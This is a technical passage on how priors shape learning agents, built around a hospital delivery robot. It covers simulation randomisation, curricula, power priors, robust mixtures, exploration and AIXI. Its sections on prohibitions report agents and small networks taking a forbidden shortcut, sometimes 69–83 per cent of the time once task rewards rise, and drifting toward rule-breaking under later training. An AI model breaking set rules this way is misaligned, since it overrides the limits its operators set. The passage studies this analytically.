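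The robot faces a new hospital. A hierarchical model represents the differences between hospitals explicitly, but a network learns to expect them only if its training tables contain groups that differ. Prior Labs has since changed its generator to produce more realistic tables of this kind, with test rows from a different group. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's report on the resulting model, states that the model matches the best conventional methods on grouped and time-ordered data with up to 100,000 rows. Conventional neural networks still lead when larger tables are included. The company also made its network about four times as large and changed how it encodes each cell, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new prior.

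TabPFN has done less well on medical data. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared an earlier version, TabPFN 2.5, with twelve established methods on twelve tasks. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, though mostly by less than 0.02 on the ranking score that Bouadi and colleagues used. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TabPFN, because it was compared on each task with whichever of the twelve methods did best. Shaktah and colleagues suggest that synthetic tables may not capture the noise and variety of clinical records, but they didn't test this explanation. TabPFN may also have been at a disadvantage because some of the tables were very large.

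A poor match between the generator and real data can affect a network's confidence as well as its accuracy. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's stated uncertainty depends closely on its designed prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between that prior and real loan data can make the probabilities unreliable. A bank or hospital therefore can't treat a plausible probability as evidence that the generator suits its data.

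### Randomising a simulator

Robots often practise in simulation because real practice is slow and breaks things. In domain randomisation, designers vary the simulator's settings so that the robot does not learn to depend on one version of the world. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a kitchen robot, draws an object's mass from a uniform distribution between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms, and a cabinet's height from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. These distributions are priors. A one-kilogram bag of sugar lies outside the hypothesis class, and a cabinet one metre high is five standard deviations above the mean.

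How a robot uses such a prior depends partly on its memory. A robot that remembers how an object responded to the first tug can adjust its grip, while one without memory has to use whatever way of lifting works best on average across all the masses. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes networks with memory that use what they learned from simulated tasks to adapt to new real ones after only a few trials.

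Designers disagree about how wide the ranges should be. With wide ranges, the real environment is less likely to fall outside them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this reasoning to software agents that use tools, and trains them with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools. But *PIN-WM* (2025) argues that uniform randomisation covers far more than the real world contains, which makes learning harder and often produces overcautious behaviour. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the same tendency. For instance, if the delivery robot practised with outage rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would expect the lift to be out half the time and would take the ramp on its first morning.

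Real data can help set the ranges. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes adaptive methods that use real-world observations to adjust the simulator's distribution during training. This resembles empirical Bayes, with a simulator in place of the Beta distribution. The designer could use the ten hospitals' records this way to set the spread of outage rates in her simulated buildings.

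The most realistic distribution is not always the best for training. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests five settings for a robot arm. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, and varying all five worked best. Changing the settings at every video frame worked better than changing them once per attempt, raising real-world success rates by roughly 3 to 8 per cent for the background and camera position. The extra variety may have discouraged the network from relying on the background. A closer match to reality can't explain the improvement, because real backgrounds don't change at every frame.

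The benefits of randomisation can also disappear once real data are available. *mmSimPrior* (2026) reports a test of randomisation in a system that reconstructs people's movements from radar signals. Before the system had any real data, randomisation reduced its average error in locating the body's joints from 156 to 141 millimetres. After the system had adapted to 24 real recordings, randomisation gave no further improvement.

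Results calculated in advance can be useful even if the machine they describe differs from the real one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully and colleagues gave a robot a map predicting how well thousands of behaviours would work. After damage, the robot tried a behaviour with a high predicted score, measured the result, updated the map and tried again. It found a way to compensate in less than two minutes without diagnosing the damage. Many of the map's predictions were presumably wrong by then, but they still gave the robot good behaviours to try first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, reset-free trial and error, which also learns a model of the damaged robot and uses it to plan each action.

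### Practising on difficult cases

An agent that practises on random situations spends a lot of time on ones it has already mastered. Many designers therefore use a curriculum, which selects the situations where the agent seems to have the most to learn. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this selection can distort the prior the agent acquires.

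Suppose that 90 per cent of lifts are sound and fail on 5 per cent of trips, while the other 10 per cent are worn and fail on 30 per cent. A training curriculum puts worn lifts in half of the practice buildings because they are more instructive. The robot then starts work in a real hospital, where the lift fails on one of its first five trips. With the true proportions as its prior, the robot would calculate a 16 per cent probability that the lift is worn and an expected failure rate of 9 per cent. With the curriculum's proportions, it calculates a 64 per cent probability and a failure rate of 21 per cent. It therefore switches to the ramp, although the lift is sound in about five out of six such cases.

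If the robot can observe a feature directly, the curriculum can vary it freely. Showing too many tall buildings does no harm, for example, because the robot can see how many floors there are. As long as the curriculum includes every real possibility, the distortion matters only for things the robot can't determine from what it has seen.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this with an agent that had to cross up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70 per cent of cases and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct in the other 30 per cent and gave a reward of 10. The banana was the better choice because its average reward was 3.0, against 2.1 for the apple. But an agent trained with apples correct more than 77 per cent of the time would learn to choose the apple. The agent whose curriculum kept changing the proportions did worst. Random practice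 gave an average reward of only about 1, because the agent had trouble getting through the rooms. The agent did best when its curriculum controlled the number of rooms but left the fruit at 70–30.

That remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, prevents the curriculum from giving the agent extra practice with rare hidden conditions. Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum place the robot in a building with a worn lift with any frequency. At each step, SAMPLR calculates the posterior from the true prior and the robot's observations so far, draws a hidden condition from that posterior, and trains the robot on what would happen next under that condition. After one outage in five trips, the next simulated trip would use a worn lift only 16 per cent of the time. The curriculum still affects which histories the robot practises with, but no longer distorts what it learns to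 expect after them.

They tested SAMPLR on a simulated racing car that had no way to detect patches of ice. The proportion of ice on each track was drawn from a Beta(1,15) distribution, which has a mean of about 6 per cent. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random practice | Ordinary curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from Beta(1,15) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
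| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Under normal conditions, naive grounding worked as well as SAMPLR, so SAMPLR's extra complexity is worthwhile mainly when rare conditions matter. The ordinary curriculum did worst throughout because it showed the car too little ice, not because it made the car too cautious. The lack of ice was probably due to the curriculum's measure of what remained to be learned, which increased with the available reward, and ice-free tracks offered more reward. So a designer can't assume that a curriculum will exaggerate the difficult cases.

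Curricula can also fail for simpler reasons. Bouadi and colleagues trained a network on synthetic tables that gradually went from clean to messy. It scored 0.819, below the 0.834 they got with their best fixed generator. They think the network spent too much of its limited training on easy tables.

SAMPLR also has two demanding requirements. The simulator must be able to jump to any chosen state, and the designer must know the true distribution of the hidden conditions or estimate it from samples. In the racing test, Jiang and colleagues chose Beta(1,15) themselves and could calculate the posterior exactly. The robot's designer would have to estimate the proportion of worn lifts from hospital records, and any error in that estimate would affect what the robot learned.

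## Setting how strongly the prior resists new data

A designer who expects an outage rate of 5 per cent must also decide how much evidence it should take to move the robot's estimate away from 5 per cent. The variation in outage rates between hospitals can suggest how strong to make the prior, but a handful of hospitals gives only a rough value. She therefore needs to know how much harm a wrong value would do and how to limit it.

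### Three robots and one lift

Suppose three robots start with different priors and each makes 20 trips. The first uses the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which has the weight of two imagined trips. The second uses Beta(1,19), which gives the other hospitals' records the weight of 20 trips. The third uses Beta(10,190), which gives the 200 recorded trips their full weight.

| Prior | Expected outage rate at the start | After 1 outage in 20 trips | After 6 outages in 20 trips |
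|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Beta(1,19) | 5% | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Beta(10,190) | 5% | 5.0% | 7.3% |

One outage in 20 trips matches the rate in the records, so the two informed robots stay at 5 per cent. The uniform robot's estimate is too high because one of its two imagined trips was an outage. After six outages, if the lift really fails on 30 per cent of trips, the uniform robot's estimate is nearly right, while the third robot's has hardly moved.

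Suppose again that the ramp is better when the chance of an outage is above 20 per cent. If outages continue at 30 per cent, the robot with Beta(1,19) switches to the ramp after about 30 trips. The robot with Beta(10,190) needs about 300, which is more than a week's work.

A strong prior protects the robot from overreacting to chance. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the robot's estimate after the first 20 trips has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points with a uniform prior, 2.4 with Beta(1,19) and 0.4 with Beta(10,190).

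### Discounting old evidence

Statisticians who plan clinical trials face the same problem when they have data from earlier trials. A common solution is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ L(p | old data)^a₀ × π₀(p)

Here π₀ is the prior from before the old data. Setting a₀ to 0 ignores the old data, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* rules out higher values because it rarely makes sense for old data to weigh more than new. Like the learning rate η, a₀ reduces the weight of evidence, but it applies only to the old data and leaves data from the robot's own trips at full weight.

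*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* notes that, for counts, the power prior multiplies the old counts by a₀ and adds them to the initial prior. With a₀ = 0.1, the records of 10 outages and 190 working trips add 1 and 19. Starting from a uniform prior, the result is Beta(2,20), with a mean of 9.1 per cent. The designer's Beta(1,19) leaves out the uniform prior's two imagined trips. Because the discounted records count as only 20 trips, this omission lowers the mean to 5 per cent.

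Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best discount for an agent that wants to minimise its total log loss. Let N be the number of old observations, D the KL divergence per observation between the old source and the new one, and d the number of unknown quantities (one, for the lift). The old data are then worth E observations, where

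1/E = 1/N + 2D/d

If the old and new lifts are identical, D is zero and all 200 trips count. If the old rate is 5 per cent and the new one is 11 per cent, D is about 0.023 nats and the records count as 20 trips, which is the designer's figure. With those same rates, a million recorded trips would count as only 22. If the new rate is 30 per cent, the records count as two or three trips, however many were recorded.

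The designer doesn't know the new rate, so she has to estimate D, perhaps from how much other hospitals differ. If she is unsure, she should count old records for less, because overweighting them increases the loss more than underweighting them. By Reznik's formula, giving the lift records ten times their proper weight adds 3.3 nats to the loss, while giving them a tenth of it adds 0.7. Reznik argues that an estimate within a factor of ten will do, because the loss changes slowly around the best discount, but this is too optimistic when the error gives old records too much weight.

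Giving old data full weight can lead to a large penalty. In one of Reznik's exact calculations, an event occurred in 30 per cent of 1,000 old observations and 50 per cent of 4,096 new ones. The total penalty was 67 nats when the old data were used in full, compared with 3.2 nats at the best discount.

The designer could also have picked 20 of the 200 recorded trips and counted those in full. That would be worse, because a random 20 would have about a one in three chance of containing no outages. Counting every trip at a tenth of its weight keeps the average at 5 per cent. Nor does she need to reduce a₀ as the robot gains experience. Twenty imagined trips make up half of the evidence after 20 real trips and a tenth after 180. (If the lift itself is changing, the robot should discount its own older trips too.)

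The designer can also put a prior on a₀ and estimate a₀ from the new data. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that the calculation must include a normalising constant that depends on a₀. Without it, a prior on a₀ that the designer meant to be neutral may favour some discounts over others.

Even the correct version behaves oddly. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that for a broad class of models, the learned a₀ goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, yet does not settle at 1 if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise concludes that complete pooling is impossible. Reznik finds the first result less worrying because, as N grows, the best a₀ also goes to zero, while the number of observations that the old data are worth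 does not. The second result does cause a loss, but it can be small. For the lift, stopping at half weight when full weight was right would lose about 0.1 nats.

### Mixing a strong prior with a vague one

With a discounted Beta prior, the agent's estimate is always a compromise between old and new evidence, however badly they conflict. A robust mixture lets the agent discard the old evidence when that happens. The designer gives most of the probability to a strong prior and the rest to a vague one, much as she might add a catch-all to a list of hypotheses. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets the vague prior's weight as the probability that the old evidence is irrelevant to the new case.

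Suppose she gives Beta(10,190) a weight of 90 per cent and the uniform prior 10 per cent. Bayes' rule then moves weight towards whichever prior gave the new data a higher probability.

The uniform prior makes every number of outages from 0 to 20 equally likely, so it gives six outages a probability of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Beta(10,190) gives them 0.07 per cent. Six outages are therefore about 70 times as likely under the uniform part, and its weight rises from 10 to 89 per cent. The robot's estimate is 0.89 × 31.8 + 0.11 × 7.3, or about 29 per cent.

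After one outage, the result favours the strong part, which gave it a probability of 36 per cent. The uniform part's weight falls to 1.5 per cent, and the estimate is 5.1 per cent. The robot therefore behaves almost like the one with Beta(10,190) when the records are a good guide, and almost like the uniform robot when they aren't. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) confirms that, in general, severe conflict between the prior and new data drives the vague part's weight towards 1.

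Between those extremes, the mixture's estimate can jump. It is 10 per cent after four outages in 20 trips, 19 per cent after five and 29 per cent after six. With Beta(1,19), each additional outage adds only 2.5 points. A robot using the mixture may therefore change its route because of a single outage.

The shape of the vague part also matters. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows, for normal distributions, that the updated odds depend on the vague part's centre and width as well as its weight. If a vague prior for the length of a delay spread its probability evenly from zero to a million minutes, it would give any real delay such a low probability that it could hardly ever displace the strong part. *Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis* (2018) therefore recommends making the vague part realistic and increasing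 its weight if the designer wants more protection.

For the lift, Beta(1,4) is more realistic than the uniform prior because its mean is 20 per cent and it gives little probability to the lift being broken nearly all the time. With the same 10 per cent weight, it lowers the robot's initial estimate from 9.5 to 6.5 per cent. It also reacts slightly faster, since six outages favour it over the strong part by about 94 to 1.

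The designer can use both safeguards at once. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes a "robust power prior", which mixes a discounted prior with a vague one. With 90 per cent of the weight on Beta(1,19) and 10 per cent on the uniform prior, the robot's estimate is 5.1 per cent after one outage and 24 per cent after six.

### What the safeguards cost

Over many trips, the gap in total log loss between two priors approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at the true outage rate. The table gives this limit, in nats, for each prior compared with the uniform one. A positive number means that a robot with that prior ends up with a lower total log loss than a robot with the uniform prior.

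| True outage rate | Beta(1,19) | Beta(10,190) | 90–10 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.0 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| 10% | +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 30% | −3.5 | −38 | −2.3 |

Discounting loses 1.2 nats if the records were exactly right, and gains about 35 if the lift fails on 30 per cent of trips. The mixture loses only 0.1 nats in the first case and gains even more than discounting in the second. But it does worse than discounting if the true failure rate is 10 per cent, because the strong part of the mixture is too narrow to fit that rate well and the uniform part is too broad.

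The better safeguard depends on how the designer expects the records to fail. If this lift probably differs a little from the others, she should discount the records. If the records probably apply either fully or not at all, for example because the hospital may have installed a different kind of lift, she should use a mixture.

Neither method removes the risk of relying on old evidence. Chen and colleagues warn that careless use of earlier trials can bias the results and produce more false positives than the planners intended. According to *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, borrowing typically can't improve a trial's chance of detecting a real effect if the trial must stay strictly within its limit on false positives. A hospital would have the same problem if it capped its robot's rate of false alarms about the lift, whatever the true outage rate.

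### A prohibition as an infinitely strong prior

Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the limit of an ever stronger prior and compare it with restraint that an agent learns. In their model, many copies of the agent repeatedly choose between pursuing the task and obeying the rule. For example, the delivery robot might save time by cutting through an isolation ward.

The model makes three assumptions about selection. First, the chance that the environment rewards the shortcut stays fixed, regardless of past outcomes or the copies' behaviour. Second, all the copies face the same situation, and in each generation the environment rewards the same action for all of them. Only the copies that took that action have successors. Third, there are so many copies that if each has a 20 per cent chance of taking the shortcut, exactly 20 per cent take it.

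Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations. A single copy does best by always taking it. But if every copy always takes it, the population disappears the first time the environment rewards the other action. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies take the task action, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. Any other split reduces long-run growth by the KL divergence between the environment's reward frequencies and the split.

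The agents don't know the reward frequency, so they start from a Beta(α, β) prior. They take the task action with a probability equal to their current estimate of that frequency, whereas the delivery robot takes the lift on every trip as long as its estimate is below 20 per cent. In the model, even a small credence that the shortcut is acceptable leads some copies to take it.

If staff never accept the shortcut, a robot with a uniform prior violates the rule with probability 1/2 at the first encounter, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. In a simulation where 144 equally likely situations arise over 20,000 generations, the robot encounters each situation about 139 times. Over 139 encounters, the probabilities add up to 4.5 expected violations with the uniform prior and 0.014 with a Beta(1, 10,000) prior. For any Beta(1, β) prior with finite β, the total grows without limit as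 encounters accumulate.

Brennan and colleagues also calculate what happens to a deployment of 100 copies. If the shortcut is never right, they assume a single violation by any copy ends the deployment. If it is right 5 per cent of the time, they assume the operator replaces lost copies after each encounter and the deployment ends only when no copy takes the rewarded action.

| Prior on the forbidden action | Expected violations per copy, if it is never right | Chance that 100 copies survive, if it is never right | Chance that 100 copies survive, if it is right 5% of the time |
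|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 4.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| Beta(1, 100) | 0.87 | below 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 99% point mass | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% point mass | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.005 |

A prohibition lasts only until the first time the shortcut is right, which takes 20 encounters on average. A prior with a β of 10,000 fails almost as easily. At first, almost no copies take the shortcut, and the prior updates so slowly that after 10,000 encounters the copies would still take it only half as often as they should.

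### Being nearly certain of a rule

The last two rows of the table use a point-mass mixture. The designer gives probability q to the hypothesis that the shortcut is never right, and the rest to a uniform prior. This is a robust mixture whose strong part is infinitely strong. Each time staff reject the shortcut, the robot becomes more confident that it is never right. If they accept it once, that hypothesis's probability drops to zero and the robot learns as though it had started with the uniform prior.

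If the rule is right, the expected number of violations by one copy never exceeds −ln q, however long it works. For q = 0.99, that limit is about 0.01. A large deployment multiplies the risk. With 100 copies and 60 such rules, each with q = 0.999, the chance that no violation ever occurs is about 0.0025.

If the rule is wrong, a deployment that uses the point mass has at least a 96 per cent chance of ending at the first surprise, because almost none of the 100 copies take the shortcut before then. If it survives the first surprise, it has a 97.5 per cent chance of surviving the remaining encounters, compared with 0.6 per cent for a deployment with a β of 10,000.

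The point mass's ability to learn from one example is a weakness when the example is misleading. Suppose that after 100 encounters with staff, the robot's developers train it further in a simulator that rewards only fast deliveries. The table gives the number of simulated encounters before a first violation becomes more likely than not, and the number before the robot takes the shortcut at least half the time.

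| Prior | First violation likely | Shortcut at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 12 | 100 |
| 99% point mass | 12 | 100 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 119 | 10,099 |
| Prohibition | never | never |

### What the network experiments tested

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in a simulated version of this environment. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

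The predictive network with full replay behaved much like the ideal learner. After about 139 encounters with each situation, followed by 21 in an environment that rewarded only task completion, it broke the rules 12 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the ideal learner. Predictive networks without replay broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after only three or four encounters in that environment. A network that repeated its rewarded actions and replayed its history kept following the rules.

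These results support the claim that keeping old experience in training helps preserve what a network has learned. They aren't direct evidence about strong priors or prohibitions, because the experimenters didn't install either in a network. The survival figures come from calculations about the idealised learner. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way.

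Networks that repeated their rewarded actions never broke the rules in familiar situations. But when the experimenters raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training, those networks took the forbidden action 69 to 83 per cent of the time. Perfect compliance in training is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything like a prohibition.

### Choosing between a rule and a strong prior

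A fixed rule is better than a strong prior when the designer has very good reason to think that an action is never right and a single violation would be intolerable. The advantage grows with the number of copies of the agent, because even tiny probabilities of violation add up. It also grows if later training might reward the forbidden action, since a strong prior only delays the agent's shift toward that action.

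A fixed rule is worse when the action may sometimes be right and refusing it would do serious harm. Making the prior very strong isn't much of a compromise in that case, because with a β of 10,000 the 100 copies are less safe than under a prohibition if the rule is right, and no safer if it is wrong. If a violation harms only the copy that commits it, a weaker prior that new data can change is preferable. Brennan and colleagues conclude that no design is certain to survive if one violation ends the deployment and the designer is unsure of the rule.

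The case for a prohibition depends heavily on the assumption that copies which wrongly hold back leave no successors. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues suppose instead that these copies leave half their usual number, while violators still leave none. The population then grows fastest if every copy avoids the shortcut unless it is right more than half the time. An agent can estimate how often the shortcut is right and avoid it completely while the estimate is below that threshold. This is as safe as a prohibition while the evidence supports the rule, and the agent can still change its behaviour if the evidence changes. With a uniform prior and 100 encounters with staff behind it, the agent would withstand 100 misleading encounters before its first violation. The median is 12 for an agent that takes the shortcut with a probability equal to its estimate.

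A late delivery rarely ends a robot's deployment, so this version seems closer to most hospital decisions. The model also leaves out the option of asking someone. A robot can follow a fixed rule never to enter the isolation ward without a nurse's permission, and the nurse can still let it in when the shortcut is right.

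## Setting priors for agents that choose what they observe

A robot can correct a wrong prior about the lift only if it keeps using the lift or can tell without using it whether it is working. A robot with the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), expects the lift to be out half the time, so it takes the ramp from its first morning and never makes the lift trips that would change its estimate. Similarly, a robot that has switched to the ramp after a bad month won't notice when an engineer replaces the lift's motor.

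An agent's prior influences its actions, and its actions determine which data it gets, whereas a program that only makes forecasts gets the same data whatever it predicts. If the agent's prior makes an option look worse than it is, the mistake tends to last because the agent may never try that option. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, since the agent tries the option and finds out that it is worse than expected.

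### The exploration trap

Suppose the robot knows that its usual route to the pharmacy gets it there on time on half its trips. The hospital then opens a new corridor that would get it there on time on 90 per cent of trips. The designer is thinking of crowded corridors elsewhere, so she gives the new route's success rate a Beta(1,19) prior, which has a mean of 5 per cent.

A robot that always takes the route with the higher expected success rate never enters the new corridor. At 40 trips a day, it makes 16 more late deliveries a day than it needs to, for as long as it works. If it could watch another robot use the corridor, it would prefer the new route after watching about 23 trips. If it instead had an overly optimistic Beta(19,1) prior on a corridor that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, it would give up on that corridor after about 20 trips.

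Given its prior, the robot is right not to explore, which means trying an option partly to learn about it. A careful planner weighs what it might learn from a trial against the trial's expected loss. Under Beta(1,19), one trip down the corridor loses 0.45 of a punctual delivery on average. Even if that trip revealed the corridor's true success rate, the expected benefit over the next 10,000 trips would be less than a thousandth of a delivery. Better planning therefore won't help.

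Thompson sampling is a popular rule that explores without calculating the value of information. On each trip, the robot randomly draws a success rate for each route from its posterior, then takes the route with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses a route therefore equals the posterior probability that the route is best. For the new corridor, this is the probability that a draw from Beta(1,19) exceeds 0.5, which is 0.5 to the power 19. The robot tries the corridor about once in 524,000 trips, or once in 36 years. If that trip succeeds, the posterior becomes Beta(2,19), and the robot then tries the corridor about once in 50,000 trips.

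With the weaker prior, Beta(1,3), the robot tries the corridor on one trip in eight. After one success it goes back on 31 per cent of trips, and after two successes on half of them. Each failure halves the chance of another attempt, so if the corridor never worked, the robot would try it only about ten times in 10,000 trips and make about five extra late deliveries. The stronger prior would cause about 4,000 extra late deliveries if the corridor succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

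Beta(1,3) has both a higher mean and less weight, but reducing the weight alone also helps. Beta(0.2,3.8) keeps the mean at 5 per cent but has the weight of only four imagined trips. A robot with that prior tries the corridor about once in 125 trips, or once every three days. A designer therefore has reason to use weaker priors for options the agent can learn about only by choosing them than for things it will observe anyway.

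### What a wrong prior costs in reward

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove that, for any prior, an agent choosing n times among K options has an average regret over that prior of at most 14√(nK). For two routes and 10,000 trips, that is at most 1,980 lost deliveries. The bound on the average loss per trip shrinks as n grows.

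This average does not protect a designer against a bad prior. Under Beta(1,19), the new corridor beats the usual route in only one hospital in 524,000, so the hospital in the example hardly affects the average.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, instead ask how much reward the agent loses (its regret) in one particular environment. In their main case, the agent has two options and two models of the rewards they give, and it assigns the true model a prior probability p. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the upper bounds, they also assume that no reward is more than a fixed number of times as probable under one model as under the other. The worst-case regret over T choices grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

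Their worst case for a small p closely resembles the corridor. One option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds slightly more often under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. With p at 1 per cent and 10,000 trips, the corridor would succeed on either 53.5 or 46.5 per cent of trips. If the higher rate is true, a robot that knew this would make about 354 more deliveries than one that always took the other option. But a robot using Thompson sampling starts by trying the corridor on one trip in a hundred. At that rate it would make only 100 tries in all, too few to distinguish the two rates reliably, so on average it misses most of the 354 extra deliveries.

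The proofs use the fact that, if the true model is on the list, Bayesian updating keeps 1 divided by the agent's credence in it constant on average, whatever the agent does. So if the agent starts with 1 per cent credence in the true model, the chance that this credence ever falls to 0.1 per cent is at most one in ten. Misleading evidence rarely makes the agent rule out the true model, so the regret comes mostly from gathering evidence too slowly.

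A poor prior therefore does more harm when an agent chooses actions than when it only predicts. Cutting p by a factor of 100 adds at most 4.6 nats to a predictor's total log loss, however long it runs, but multiplies the worst-case regret by ten. Liu and Li extend the lower bounds to any countable list of models with two options, and leave open whether matching upper bounds hold for such lists. Their theorems don't directly cover Beta(1,19), which gives every exact success rate a probability of zero. The theorems also assume no structure among the models. When similar models lead to similar data, Thompson sampling can do well even though the prior gives each model a tiny probability.

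### Nearly correct priors and short tasks

A designer who has fitted a prior to good records may be more interested in the cost of a small error. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by total variation distance, ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. They suppose that nature draws the environment from the true prior, and compare Thompson sampling with that prior to Thompson sampling with the wrong one. Over H steps, the average difference in reward is at most

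2 × H² × ε × B

where B is the largest possible gap in average reward between the best and worst options.

The bound comes from comparing the two agents step by step. At any step, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, so their choices differ with probability at most 2ε. Over H steps, the probability that their histories differ is at most 2Hε. If their histories do differ, the agents can differ by at most B on each of the H steps, which gives the second factor of H.

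If ε is 0.01 and B is 1, the wrong prior reduces the total reward by at most 0.5 over five steps. At 50 steps the bound reaches 50, the maximum total reward, so it is uninformative for a robot that makes 40 trips a day for years. It is more useful for short tasks, such as choosing the few recommendations a news site can make before a new visitor leaves. A better proof couldn't remove the H² growth in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, though their construction needs far more options than steps.

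The theorem covers any two priors, even if the agent's prior leaves out some environments. Leaving out an environment that occurs 1 per cent of the time makes ε at least 0.01. But the result is an average, so an agent could lose almost everything in the omitted environment and still satisfy it. The theorem also requires that small changes in the posterior cause only small changes in how often the agent chooses each option. A robot that always takes the route with the higher mean doesn't qualify, because a tiny change in its prior can reverse its choice on every trip.

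The bound extends to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next. In *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, Li and Luo (2024) study an agent that draws a complete model of the environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for one episode, and then updates the posterior. They assume that the environment's behaviour is a weighted mixture of known patterns, with only the weights unknown. Their bound on regret falls as the prior becomes more informative, meaning that the prior variance of those weights is lower. Over 100 episodes, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 divides the bound by about 2.6.

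But Li and Luo average regret over the prior, so they assume the prior is correct. If a designer narrows the prior without evidence, the formula gives a smaller number, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues apply their bound to an agent that meets many related tasks and estimates the prior from them. When each option's success rate in a task is drawn from that option's own Beta distribution, the agent spends some early tasks trying each option at least twice. It then fits the Beta distributions to the mean and spread of the results, much as the designer estimated how lifts vary between hospitals. Trying an option only once per task would let the agent estimate the option's average success rate, but not how much that rate varies between tasks.

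The number of tasks needed grows as 1/ε². To keep the loss constant as the task length H grows, ε must shrink as 1/H², so by this bound, doubling the task length requires learning from sixteen times as many tasks.

In one simulation, the agent chose ten times among six options. The options formed two groups of three, and average payoffs were strongly correlated within each group. An agent that learned both the averages and the correlations over 5,000 exploratory tasks eventually performed about as well as one given the correct prior. The performance of an agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that.

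The exploratory tasks matter because the agent tries every option in them, whatever its current prior. A designer who relies on records of ordinary operation may have no data on some options. If earlier robots all avoided new corridors, the designer can't learn from their logs whether any of those corridors was good.

### Two bad universal priors

Giving the agent a universal prior, which excludes no computable environment, does not guarantee that it will avoid the trap. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI has a universal prior and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct two universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly, in a setting where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

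The indifference prior applies to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. For example, the robot's "lift" and "ramp" commands might be swapped on any trip, according to a list of m coin flips made in advance. Every list is equally likely, so the robot expects the same result from either command, and learning that they were swapped on one trip doesn't help it predict the next. Leike and Hutter choose a programming language in which every program begins with such a list. The resulting prior makes all policies equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

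The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always take the ramp". It gives most of its weight, 1/(1 + ε) for a chosen small number ε, to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The remaining ε/(1 + ε) goes to an ordinary universal prior.

With ε = 0.05, the robot assigns a probability of 95.2 per cent to leaving the ramp ending all reward. Even if the lift gave the maximum reward in every other environment, the expected reward from trying it would be only 4.8 per cent of the maximum. So a robot that expects 10 per cent of the maximum from the ramp will stay there, although the lift might give it ten times as much. It would have reason to leave only if the reward it expected from the ramp fell below 4.8 per cent of the maximum.

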